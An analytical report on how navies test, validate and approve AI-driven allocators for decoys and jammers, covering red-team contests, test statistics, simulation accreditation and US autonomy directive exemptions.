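Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the GPS-guided Excalibur shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. He also said that a new weapon's peak lasts about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes his statement. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports the same fall in accuracy, citing an interview. Because the figures are identical, the two accounts probably share an origin and count as one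 piece of evidence.

Estimates for drones are a little slower. David Axe, writing for the US think tank CEPA, cites the analyst Samuel Bendett, who put the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months, and the journalist David Kirichenko, who put it at a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Axe compares this with a US development cycle of three or four years. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) likewise describes development that normally takes years shrinking to weeks or even days.

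Better jamming could not counter some of the adaptations. From 2024, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, both sides used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. An allocator that had learned the perfect jamming response to every radio-controlled drone would have been useless against them.

This evidence is mostly about cheap drones and shells on land. Anti-ship missiles are rarer and more expensive, and their makers probably change them less often. At sea, Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukraine's drone boats moving through three stages between 2022 and 2025, from single raids to coordinated groups with different roles, which is closer to one change a year. A navy facing missiles therefore probably has more time between changes than an infantry brigade facing drones, but it may face drones as well, and the same shipboard allocator would have to handle both.

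### Libraries, retraining and learning in the field

A system can keep up with an adapting enemy in three ways. Analysts ashore can update its library, engineers can retrain the software on recent recordings and send out a new version, or the software can learn aboard the ship.

| | Time to change | What protects the ship | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Weeks to months for one known threat | Engineers test each response before use | The enemy changes again before the update arrives |
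| Retrained ashore | Perhaps days to weeks, if testing keeps up | Engineers test each version before release | Planted data, or a new version that handles an old threat worse |
| Field-learning | Seconds to minutes, as the goal | Limits that the designer set in advance | The enemy teaches it, and nobody has tested the result |

The figure for retraining is a rough guess because it depends almost entirely on how quickly a navy can test a new version. Vedula and colleagues found that methods for checking software that learns had not caught up with the software, and that a shortage of good, labelled signals held the field back more than a shortage of algorithms.

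The value of updating quickly depends on how often the enemy changes. In a made-up example, a response works 80% of the time while it's up to date and 20% of the time after the enemy changes something. A library update takes 90 days, retraining takes 15 days and field learning takes one day. If the enemy changes every 60 days, each library update arrives after the next change, so the library is always out of date and works 20% of the time. The retrained system is out of date for 15 of every 60 days and works 65% of the time on average. The field-learning system works 79% of the time.

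The case for field learning may be strong against a fast enemy, but it weakens if the enemy can mislead the learner. If a misled learner works 20% of the time, its advantage over retraining disappears once the enemy misleads it for about 14 days in every 60. If the enemy changes only once a year, retraining averages about 0.78 and field learning about 0.80, and 14 misled days in the whole year eliminate the difference. Against a slow enemy, field learning adds a new risk for a gain of about two percentage points.

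Honcharuk argues in an LSE essay (2026) that the winner is whoever innovates faster than the opponent adapts. In the model, a library that takes 90 days to update loses nearly all its effectiveness against an enemy that adapts every 60 days, and does tolerably, at about 0.65, against one that adapts yearly. Moving from the library to retraining brings the larger gain in both cases and doesn't require anyone to trust an untested response, so it is probably the place for most ships to start.

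A designer can also let the software learn a little on board. Vedula and colleagues recommend that the Air Force first field what they call adaptive systems, which recognise variations on a known threat that engineers anticipated and need less data than systems that learn. A similar compromise for an allocator is to let the software adjust its table between port visits, but only within a band. If the entry for D against A may not fall below 0.6 without a person's approval, staged failures can't push it below the break-even point of 0.5. The same limit applies when the failures are genuine, so the software should alert the crew when an entry reaches the edge of its band.

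### Designing the adversarial test

Ordinary tests run the allocator against raids written beforehand or, as in the decoy game of Gombolay and colleagues, generated at random by a computer. Neither method searches for weaknesses in the allocator. Testing against an enemy who adapts requires a red team, people who play the enemy and try to win.

The red team has to be independent of the supplier and of the office that wants the system to pass. It should also be independent of the people who wrote the simulated threats, because they would bring the same assumptions about what an enemy would try. Its members should get credit for each weakness they find, so that a clean result doesn't just reflect a lack of effort.

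The red team also needs to know the algorithm. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy has the machine and lacks only the key. The same assumption suits an allocator, because it will be installed on many ships and many people will handle its software. The red team should get the objective function, the effectiveness table, the hard limits and the bounds on randomness, but not the random draws. A second red team that can only watch the ship's responses from outside makes a useful comparison. If it does much worse than the informed team, the ship's defence depends on keeping the algorithm secret, and a single theft could expose every ship with the same software.

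The test has to run for repeated rounds, with the red team seeing what happened and changing its attack each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an allocator stops 80%, 70%, 55%, 50% and 50% of the missiles over five rounds, while a simple fixed rule stops 70%, 60%, 55%, 55% and 55%. The allocator has the higher average, 61% to 59%, but an enemy with time to study both ends up doing better against the allocator. The supplier should therefore report the results of every round. The red team should also attack the fixed rule and a trained crew as hard as it attacks the allocator, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness comes from the software or the ship. The number of runs needed in each round should be decided as part of validation.

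Several rules of the contest decide whether it finds anything:

- The red team may invent threats as well as choose from the table, subject to a referee who rules out the physically impossible. A contest restricted to radio-controlled drones would never have produced the fibre-optic one.
- It may spend cheap false contacts to empty the launchers, and the score includes a second raid against whatever stock is left.
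- If the system learns, the red team may feed it misleading engagements for weeks before the scored raids. Testers then stop the deception and count how many engagements the system needs to recover.
- A supervising crew takes part in some of the rounds, with the same displays it would have at sea, because the effect of randomness on supervision only shows up when somebody is supervising.
- Afterwards, investigators get the logs of some runs with planted data and some with a faulty sensor, without being told which is which. If they can't tell them apart, the navy won't be able to at sea either.

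The red team also has to be quick. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* calls for wartime fast lanes for testing military AI, agreed in advance, with logging, verification and red-teaming built in. The cycles in Ukraine suggest how fast the testing must be. If a red-team exercise takes a year to organise, the enemy will have changed several times since planning began. A navy would do better to keep a small team and a working simulator ready, and run a short contest whenever intelligence staff report a new kind of attack.

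## Validating the system before a service takes it

A red team can find only the weaknesses that its simulator can reproduce. Before a service takes an allocator, somebody therefore has to validate it by showing that the software, and the simulation behind its test results, match the real situation closely enough for their intended use. Testers usually start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones. They check the code and the model, run simulated raids, feed simulated signals to the real equipment, go to a test range, and finally give the system to a service crew. Each stage replaces something artificial with something real and allows far fewer runs.

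The first four stages mostly count as developmental testing and the last as operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers US Air Force systems, describes developmental testing as checking a system against its contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in the environment where they would use it.

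### Checking the code and the model

Testers can often work out the best plan for a small raid without using the allocator. The earlier raid with jammer J and decoy D has nine plans, so a short program can score them all, compare the best with the allocator's choice, and repeat this for thousands of other small raids. If the supplier says that the allocator finds the optimum, a single disagreement means that at least one of the two programs has a bug.

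The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, lists other useful techniques. In fuzz testing, testers feed the program random or malformed input, such as a missile at a negative distance. In differential testing, they run two programs on the same input and investigate every difference.

Hard limits, such as a ban on launches towards a friendly ship, should have a separate check. Engineers can put a small program between the allocator and the launcher to reject any plan that breaks a limit. The program is short enough for people to read line by line, and sometimes they can prove that it works correctly whatever the allocator does. If a forbidden plan gets past it even once, testing should stop until engineers know why, because every later stage costs more and covers fewer cases.

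Software that learned from data also needs to be tested on data its developers have never seen. If a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100 test cases, and every version is really right 80% of the time, the best will score about 87% by luck. Under the Pentagon's manual, developers and testers share one test set, but testers also keep an independent set that has no examples in common with the others. The independent set should include false inputs and situations unlike those in training. If the software scores much lower on this set than on the shared one, it should go back to its developers.

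Correct code is still no evidence that the effectiveness table is right.

### Simulated raids, and how many are enough

Testers can simulate whole raids and count failures, but they first have to define a failure. A hit on the ship doesn't by itself mean the allocator failed, because a decoy that works 80% of the time will sometimes fail even when it was the best possible choice. Better signs of failure are a plan that breaks a limit, arrives too late, or has an expected loss that exceeds the best plan's by more than an agreed margin.

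If each independent trial fails with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a clean run long enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 10% takes 29 independent trials with no failures. Showing that it is under 1% takes 299. If there is one failure, the totals rise to 46 and 473.

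The 95% confidence level protects the navy from accepting a bad system, but it does little to protect the supplier of a good one. An allocator with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Its supplier will want to try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. An allocator that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Testers should therefore set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, and count every attempt.

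In a hypothetical case, ten types of threat arrive four at a time, with repeats allowed, which gives 715 possible mixes. Testing each mix 299 times takes 213,785 raids, which would use up 855,140 target missiles in live trials. A laboratory running one raid every ten minutes on real equipment, day and night, would need four years. If a simulated raid takes two minutes on one computer, a hundred computers would finish in three days. Only simulation can supply so many runs, so any judgment of the allocator depends on whether the simulation is valid.

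Testers can cut the number of runs in two ways. They could draw 299 raids at random from the 715 mixes, and if none failed, that would show that the overall failure rate is below 1%. But an allocator that always failed on seven of the mixes would also have an overall rate just under 1%, and a competent enemy would look for those seven. Combinatorial testing, which the Pentagon's manual also lists, is safer. Nine well-chosen raids are enough to include every pair of different threat types, and 30 are enough for every trio. At 299 trials each, that is 2,691 runs for pairs or 8,970 for trios. The saving depends on no fault needing a larger combination to appear, and testers would still have to add raids of a single type and vary the timing and direction.

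Comparing two systems can take more runs than looking for failures. In the invented red-team contest, the allocator ended up stopping 50% of missiles and the fixed rule 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, testers would need roughly 1,600 missiles against each system, if the outcomes were independent. Running both systems through the same simulated raids reduces the number needed.

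More runs can't correct an error that all the runs share. If the simulated missile is easier to fool than the real one, 213,785 raids give a very precise estimate of how the allocator performs against the simulated missile rather than the real one. A navy can reasonably stop at this stage if the allocator does no better than the rule its ships already use, but a good result only justifies moving to the next stage.

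### Real equipment, test ranges and crews

In the third stage, the allocator runs on the ship's own computer alongside its other software, while signal generators imitate missile radars for the ship's receiver. Testers can then find out whether tracks arrive late, the receiver reports one missile as two, or the processor is too busy to finish a plan. Testing should stop if the slowest plans take longer than the crew would have. Laboratory tests can't establish whether a missile would follow the decoy, because the missile is still simulated in software.

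At a test range, the decoys, sea and weather are real, but target drones usually stand in for the missiles. For safety, the US Navy has used an unmanned ship, the former USS Paul F. Foster, in tests of close-in defence. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the Navy expects to retire the ship in fiscal 2029 and has not settled on a replacement. The office also wants better electronic payloads for the target drones, so that they imitate the threats accurately and the ship's combat system responds as it would in combat. Without them, a decoy's success against a drone does not show that it would draw off the real missile.

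Range trials are also few. Even a respectable campaign of twelve trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 22%. The trials are more valuable for checking the simulation than for estimating the failure rate. If a result falls outside what the simulation predicted, the right response is to return to the simulation stage, even when the result is better than expected.

Service crews then operate the system and find faults that the earlier stages missed. For example, FlightGlobal quotes the test office's finding that the Next Generation Jammer, a pod for a US Navy electronic-attack aircraft, did as well as its predecessor, and sometimes better, against the threats on open-air ranges. The office still judged it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. An infrared sensor pod for the Navy's fighters passed its detection tests but averaged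 12 hours between failures, against a requirement of 40. Contractors had maintained the infrared pods, so the office couldn't say whether sailors could maintain them.

Operational tests often find shortcomings. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Operational testing of an allocator should also measure the operators' workload and compare losses with and without the software. If the crew does better alone, or keeps switching the allocator off, the navy should not accept it for delegation. The tests will include few raids, so they can reveal a large problem but can't rule out a rare one.

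The choice of raids matters more when there are few of them. *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, found that Navy policy doesn't ensure consistent participation in the teams that plan ship tests. The auditors argue that involving warfighters more and improving testing tools could make the tests timelier and more useful.

### Accrediting a simulation

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the code does what its designers specified. They validate it by comparing its results with the real world for one stated use. An official then accredits it by accepting its results as evidence for that use only.

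Comparing the simulation with a live trial is most useful when the engineers write down their prediction beforehand. After the trial, someone can usually adjust a few settings until the simulation matches it, but the adjusted simulation may not match the next trial. If the engineers do adjust it, they need to compare it with new trials.

Counting successes in live trials is a weak test of a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulation predicts a decoy will work 80% of the time, and the navy will accept the simulation if the decoy works in at least six of eight live trials. If the prediction is right, the navy will still reject the simulation 20% of the time. If the decoy works only half the time, the navy will accept the simulation 14% of the time. No other pass mark does much better with eight trials. Testers can learn more from each trial by also recording when the decoy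 began to work, the missile's path and when it started to turn, and comparing these with the prediction. A simulation that gets the outcome right but the path wrong will probably be wrong about another raid.

Accreditation should also state which conditions the live data don't cover. If all the trials had one or two missiles, a prediction about four is an extrapolation, and a reviewer should ask what supports it. The Navy handled this properly with its new class of refuelling ships. It found that its damage model couldn't represent underwater weapons, so it did not fully accredit the model. DOT&E judged the rest of the evidence adequate to assess the ships' survivability. For the Zumwalt-class destroyers, the Navy finished its vulnerability report without accrediting the model or updating it to match the ships as built. DOT&E concluded that nobody can validate those findings as accurate.

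Missile defence has the same difficulty. Early in 2025 the Navy planned to fire live missiles from the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford at targets imitating anti-ship missiles. It needs the results to validate the simulation that predicts how the ship would perform against the full range of such missiles. Unplanned maintenance prevented the firings, and DOT&E reported no new date. The Combat System Test Bed, the simulation for the newest version of the Aegis combat system, is further behind. DOT&E expects the Navy to accredit it in fiscal 2028, though the first ship with that version of Aegis was delivered in June 2023. A live test of an older version aboard the cruiser USS Chosin revealed tracking problems, but faults in the ship itself cut the test short.

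### Enemy seekers known only from intelligence

Whether a decoy works depends on the missile's seeker, the sensor and software that choose its target. Testers don't have the seekers of most enemy missiles. Intelligence agencies may have recordings of a seeker's radar signals, but testers can learn little from them about how the software chooses between a ship and a decoy. If the enemy reserves a mode for wartime, the agencies may have no recording of it. Testers therefore score the decoy against a model of the seeker, which is partly an educated guess.

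DOT&E reports that only two threat models validated by the intelligence community were available for operational tests of recent shipboard EW programmes. In the invented case of ten threat types, two validated models would cover five of the 715 mixes, and the other 710 would each include at least one missile without a validated model. The office adds that peer competitors are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, high-fidelity models.

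Testers can at least keep the uncertainty visible. Suppose analysts have two rival models of missile A's seeker. Decoy D works with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The analysts think the first is 70% likely to be right, so the average is 0.72. That is well above 0.5, the point at which the best plan in the earlier example changes, so a report giving only the average would support using D against A. But there is a 30% chance that this is the worse plan, and only better intelligence or a captured missile will reduce that chance, not further simulation. The supplier should therefore report results for each model separately. If the decoy draws a missile onto a ship it would otherwise have missed under any plausible model, the process should stop until someone with the authority to accept the risk has reviewed the finding.

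### The Electronic Warfare Test Bed

The US Navy's programme to upgrade the AN/SLQ-32 includes a simulation effort of this kind. According to the Navy's budget request of February 2020, work on Block 3, the new jammer, included developing an Electronic Warfare Test Bed "to validate system performance". The same paragraph of the request covers the software that coordinates soft kill and manages the jammer's engagements. A test bed that simulated both would be the natural place to run hundreds of thousands of raids.

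The test bed can validate the jammer only if someone has validated the test bed itself, and there is little public information about it. DOT&E's latest account of the programme doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the Navy has accredited it for operational testing or which threats it can simulate. The shortage of validated threat models would limit any such test bed, however good its software.

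The live tests that could check it have slipped repeatedly.

| | Block 2 (receiver) | Block 3 (jammer) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Full rate approved in September 2016 | Initial low rate authorised in January 2019 |
| Operational testing | First round finished in fiscal 2016, follow-on round expected in fiscal 2022 and now in fiscal 2026 | Due to start in September 2025, but not started |
| Public verdict on effectiveness | Insufficient data | None |

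The causes are mostly practical. After an earlier shortage of ships and test resources, the Navy had USS Mason for the Block 2 test in fiscal 2025, but bad weather and equipment-related problems with the ship prevented the test. USS Pinckney was not available for Block 3 in September 2025. The test equipment still lacks the more demanding threats that DOT&E has requested since its fiscal 2021 report, though DOT&E now describes the Navy as working to fund them. It says an adequate evaluation of both blocks requires these threats and a realistically crowded radio environment.

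Block 3 production did not wait for validation. Shephard Media's *NAVSEA orders additional naval EW systems from Northrop Grumman* dates the first Block 3 production to January 2019. ASDNews' *NGC Awarded Contract Modification for SEWIP Block 3 Maritime Electronic Attack System* (2026) reports an order for up to nine more systems, placed in the same month as the test office's report. Inside Defense describes a similar problem earlier in the programme. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy would have to spend additional money on deficiencies it had not resolved before or after entering full-rate production.

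Buying early can be reasonable. Ships face missiles now, and a new jammer that crews operate by hand may well be better than an old one, even if nobody has measured the difference. The Navy would lose little by waiting to decide on delegation. It could install the equipment, use the software only for decision support, and collect evidence at sea while it waits for a test slot.

### The test office and its guidance

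By press accounts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The effect is hard to measure so far because the office's latest report covers the year to September 2025, only four months of which followed the order. The office plans to study how "recent T&E workforce reductions" have affected expertise across the Pentagon's testing organisations. The one visible gap is that nobody from the office observed an August 2025 cyber test of the Pentagon's office software, "due to staffing shortages".

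DOT&E's totals for fiscal 2025 were much like those of the previous nine years. It approved 87 test plans and judged the testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations where it assessed adequacy. At the end of September it had 173 systems under oversight, nearly four for each person left under the order. In July it stopped overseeing the operational testing of a Navy anti-ship missile, which the Navy doesn't expect to finish testing until fiscal 2027. The report does not connect that decision with staffing. The AN/SLQ-32 upgrade is still under oversight.

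Checking other people's simulations is probably the work most at risk, because it takes specialists a long time and nobody on a ship notices if it isn't done. The office refused to approve one test plan and one master test plan that year, both because the resources for validating simulations were insufficient. A smaller office may find fewer such cases, so a fall in refusals wouldn't necessarily mean that test plans had improved.

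The Pentagon's guidance on AI is newer than most of the equipment. The office's manual dates from December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February, and Department of Defense (2025) guidance on developmental tests of autonomous systems followed in September. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the department's office for developmental testing, acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging.

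Validation is also harder when one organisation develops the software and another tests it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many methods from machine-learning research don't suit Pentagon programmes for this reason. Testers who don't have the training data or the network's internals can't use methods that need them. The navy can largely avoid this problem if the contract gives its testers access to the training data, the network's internals, the objective function and the effectiveness table.

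The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as the apprentice in Gombolay and colleagues' decoy game learned from expert players. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until the test procedures mature, so it does not cover an allocator trained by playing simulated raids. A conventional solver with a fixed table may not count as AI. The sample sizes and the doubts about enemy seekers are the same for all three kinds of allocator, so a reviewer should ask for the same evidence for each.

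### Systems that change after testing

All the evidence so far concerns one version of the software. A navy can keep that version, let it learn within limits, or test each new version, and each choice has different drawbacks.

Frozen software is the cheapest to test, but its table goes out of date when the enemy changes. The combat system around a frozen allocator also keeps changing. DOT&E lists six planned deliveries within a single Aegis build, and any of them could alter the tracks or the timing that the allocator relies on. Shrinking a trained network to fit a ship's computer can change its behaviour too, and the Pentagon instructs testers in its manual to look for this. Freezing therefore has to cover the table, the solver, the computer and the interfaces, and testers have to repeat the equipment tests whenever one of them changes.

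Bounded learning, in which the software adjusts its table within a set band, takes more testing than it may seem to. With ten threat types and two countermeasures, the table has 20 entries, and checking every combination of their highest and lowest permitted values would mean testing more than a million tables, each with its own set of raids. Even that would leave gaps, because a value in the middle of a band can lead the allocator to a plan it would not choose at either end.

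Narrow bands need less testing, but they also reduce the benefit. In the earlier example, the entry for D against A could move between 0.6 and 0.9 without changing the best plan, so testers have nothing extra to check in that raid and the ship gains nothing from the learning. Learning can change the best plan only when the band contains a break-even point, and then a false lesson could do harm. A sensible compromise is to let the software choose among, say, three complete tables that engineers have tested ashore. This triples the testing, to 641,355 runs in the invented case, but prevents the software from using a table that nobody has examined.

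Retesting each update gives the strongest evidence, and the number of runs needed depends on what changed. If engineers revise the entries for one threat type, only the 220 of 715 mixes containing that type need retesting, which takes 65,780 runs. If they change the solver or retrain a network, every mix needs testing again. According to the Pentagon's manual, training can produce different models from the same data, so a network retrained with one new threat in its data may handle an old one differently.

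The main drawback of testing is usually the time it takes. In the earlier model, a response works 80% of the time until the enemy changes something and 20% after that, and the enemy changes something every 60 days. If engineers need 5 days to prepare an update and a full set of tests takes another 40, the response works 35% of the time on average. With a shorter set of tests that takes 10 days, the average is 65%. With no tests it is 75%, provided that every update is good.

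If a bad update works only 20% of the time until the next one replaces it, skipping the 10-day tests improves the ship's own defence on average as long as fewer than about one update in five is bad. That calculation leaves out neighbouring ships. An untested update can also break a protection for them, so the quick checks on hard limits should run on every version. Most of the other tests can be chosen according to what the update changed.

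A navy that chooses regular software updates has to pay for regular tests, and the plan tends to fail when it doesn't. The US Navy is moving its F/A-18 fighters and EA-18G jamming aircraft to yearly software releases. In the last release under the old system, operational tests found several problems, and the Navy issued three corrected versions. Its test squadron then finished the remaining test events for the F/A-18 but lacked the money to finish those for the EA-18G, and the Navy doesn't intend to complete them. Testing of the next release had already begun, and DOT&E advised the Navy to finish dedicated operational tests of it before fielding later releases.

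## Approval, handover and changes after fielding

After testing, someone has to approve the allocator for use. In the United States, the main rule for weapons that act by themselves is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is best known for requiring senior officials to sign off on autonomous weapons. Most soft-kill allocators don't need this senior sign-off, so a reviewer has to know which other duties still apply.

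### Is an allocator a weapon system?

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery that make them usable. An allocator on a laboratory laptop becomes part of a weapon system when it is connected to a decoy launcher, provided that decoys count as weapons.

The directive appears to cover the allocator. It applies to non-kinetic force, meaning force that works without physical impact, and it exempts systems that use only such force from senior review. That exemption would be pointless if jammers were outside the directive. A supplier might argue that the allocator isn't covered, because a decoy destroys nothing and the directive excludes unguided munitions, which could describe a simple chaff round. But a navy loses little by treating the allocator as covered, because the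 exemptions spare it the senior review and it should do most of the remaining duties anyway.

The status of the software by itself is less settled. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argue that people still read the directive with a drone or missile in mind. They want software that selects targets and directs force to count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. They are thinking of strike networks, but an allocator that also fires interceptors would fit their definition. One that only jams might not, because the definition covers only actions that can lead to a kill or to destruction.

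### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. The software may still rank those targets and time the shots. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It counts as autonomous even if a person can override it.

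The classification therefore depends on whether a person picks the target, and hardly at all on whether a person picks the countermeasure. Suppose the officer marks the four missiles of the invented raid on the display, and the allocator decides which countermeasure each one gets and when. The system is semi-autonomous, even though the officer has delegated the whole allocation. (The Pentagon gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific group, so a particular salvo of missiles presumably counts as one too.) If the officer instead switches on a mode that responds to any missile of a known type, the system is autonomous, because a type of target isn't a specific group.

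A buyer learns little from the word "semi-autonomous" on a data sheet. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy limit how crews use them. A system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous under the directive, however rarely the crew uses the autonomous mode. That could matter for SKCS, the US Navy's soft-kill coordinator, because the Navy did not define its "automatic" engagements.

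### The exemptions from senior review

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers.

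Two exemptions matter for an allocator. The local-defence exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage materiel (equipment rather than people) to protect crewed ships or bases from time-critical or saturation attacks. The defence can be networked, so a helicopter's jamming pod that protects a nearby destroyer qualifies. The non-kinetic exemption covers systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and does not require supervision.

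| Arrangement | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Crew orders each action, or marks the missiles and lets the software match countermeasures to them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Jammers and decoys act automatically, and the crew can stop them | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Jammers and decoys act automatically, and nobody can stop them in time | Autonomous | Probably not |
| The same allocator also fires interceptors, and the crew can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
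| The same allocator also fires interceptors, and nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous | Yes |

A navy can therefore probably delegate soft kill completely, leaving the crew no chance to intervene, without approval from the Pentagon's senior officials. This is uncertain because the non-kinetic exemption refers to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and the programme's lawyers would have to decide whether that directive covers a missile decoy. They would also have to decide whether a decoy is still "non-lethal" when the missile it diverts may hit a merchant ship. It probably is, because the wording concerns the force that the system applies to its target, but the officials who wrote it may not have considered cases like the Atlantic Conveyor.

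The local-defence exemption requires effective supervision, meaning that operators must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A jammer easily meets this condition. With a decoy, the crew needs a usable veto before launch, so an allocator that leaves them one second arguably no longer qualifies.

A small software update can move an allocator from one row of the table to another, for example by adding interceptors to the things it assigns. Combatant commanders need specific approval to modify or use a system in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. The directive also calls for a written record of why a system is exempt, made before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer should ask for that record early and check that it describes the current software.

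### What remains without the review

An exempt system does not need the signatures, but most other requirements still apply. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous system must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The service must test the system, obtain a legal review, and certify that operators have the right training. These duties apply however the navy buys the system, and whether or not DOT&E oversees it.

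Testing must give confidence that the system works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Repeated rounds against a red team come much closer to that standard than scripted raids do. The Department of Defense also lists spoofing, decoys and jamming among the causes of a weapon's "failure", so if false contacts empty the launchers in a test, the supplier can't excuse the result as enemy action.

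Under the same definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. This sensibly guards against excessive caution, because a system that never engages anything doesn't meet the definition.

The Pentagon has never said exactly what "appropriate" human judgment means, but the term doesn't require an order for each launch. Choosing the mode and setting limits before a raid can plausibly count. The display must also make clear which actions the crew performs and which the system performs. If the system can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. With 12 seconds to choose, asking may have the same effect as stopping, so the designers should decide beforehand which one the allocator does.

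The rules for exempt allocators are weakest on harm to bystanders. In senior review, officials verify that the design and its intended use account for "risks to non-targets", but an exempt allocator is not subject to that explicit check. The general duties partly cover the risk, because the definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage. However, if a decoy sends a missile into a neighbouring ship, the missile is the enemy's, and a lawyer could argue that no American use of force hit anybody. The reviewer should still check the risks to bystanders.

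### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Tan described the update as still pending in late July, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December.

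A newer, unpublished version of the directive may exist. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg's journalists saw a copy and reported that it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A programme office should ask the under secretary for policy which version of the directive applies, and work to the 2023 text until it hears otherwise.

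A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision that compressed testing or reduced human judgment. For a soft-kill allocator, weaker testing rules would matter most, because they would remove most of the directive's remaining requirements. A looser senior review would change almost nothing, since the allocator probably doesn't have to go through it anyway.

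Some in Congress want to tighten the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the review process into law and require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Much of its language follows Coons and Reed's proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's draft, which is not binding, would also make DOT&E responsible for checking performance against adaptive adversaries, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

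### The Australian rule and the dispute over it

Australia's Defence department requires "the function and relationship between inputs and outputs" of AI to be traceable, according to its responsible AI policy as quoted in The Strategist. The policy also makes individual officials personally accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions.

In May 2026 a contributor to The Strategist, whose company works on cognitive EW, objected that a system which learns in the field can't meet this standard. Even the leading AI developers can't trace an output back through billions of parameters. A learning jammer also changes with every deployment, so nobody can fully predict it, and an official who answers personally for an unpredictable system has good reason not to field it. The contributor accepts the standard for weapons that kill, but would judge officials who field jammers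 on how well they tested the system and arranged its supervision. Soldiers already answer for whether they acted reasonably, not for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen.

If "traceable" means that someone can explain what each parameter contributed, the objection is right, but it applies equally to a large network that never learns after leaving the factory. A learning system can still be traceable in the sense that investigators can reconstruct how it produced an output. If the ship saves a copy of the model at each update, along with the inputs, they can rerun any decision, change one input at a time and see whether the output changes.

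What an allocator learns in the field is easier to trace than what a jammer learns, because it can be stored as a table. In the earlier invented example, seven staged failures were enough to change the best plan, and a log would show exactly which failure reversed it. If the allocator were built on a large network, tracing what it learned would require the saved copies.

The objection is stronger on accountability. Officials who might be held personally responsible for every bad outcome will turn down useful systems, or keep a veto that nobody can use so that someone else takes the blame. But the author says the policy already ties accountability to "reasonably anticipated impacts", which is close to what the author proposes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how an inquiry would apply those words. An official can reasonably anticipate that a learning jammer will sometimes behave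 unpredictably, and can limit its frequencies and power for that reason.

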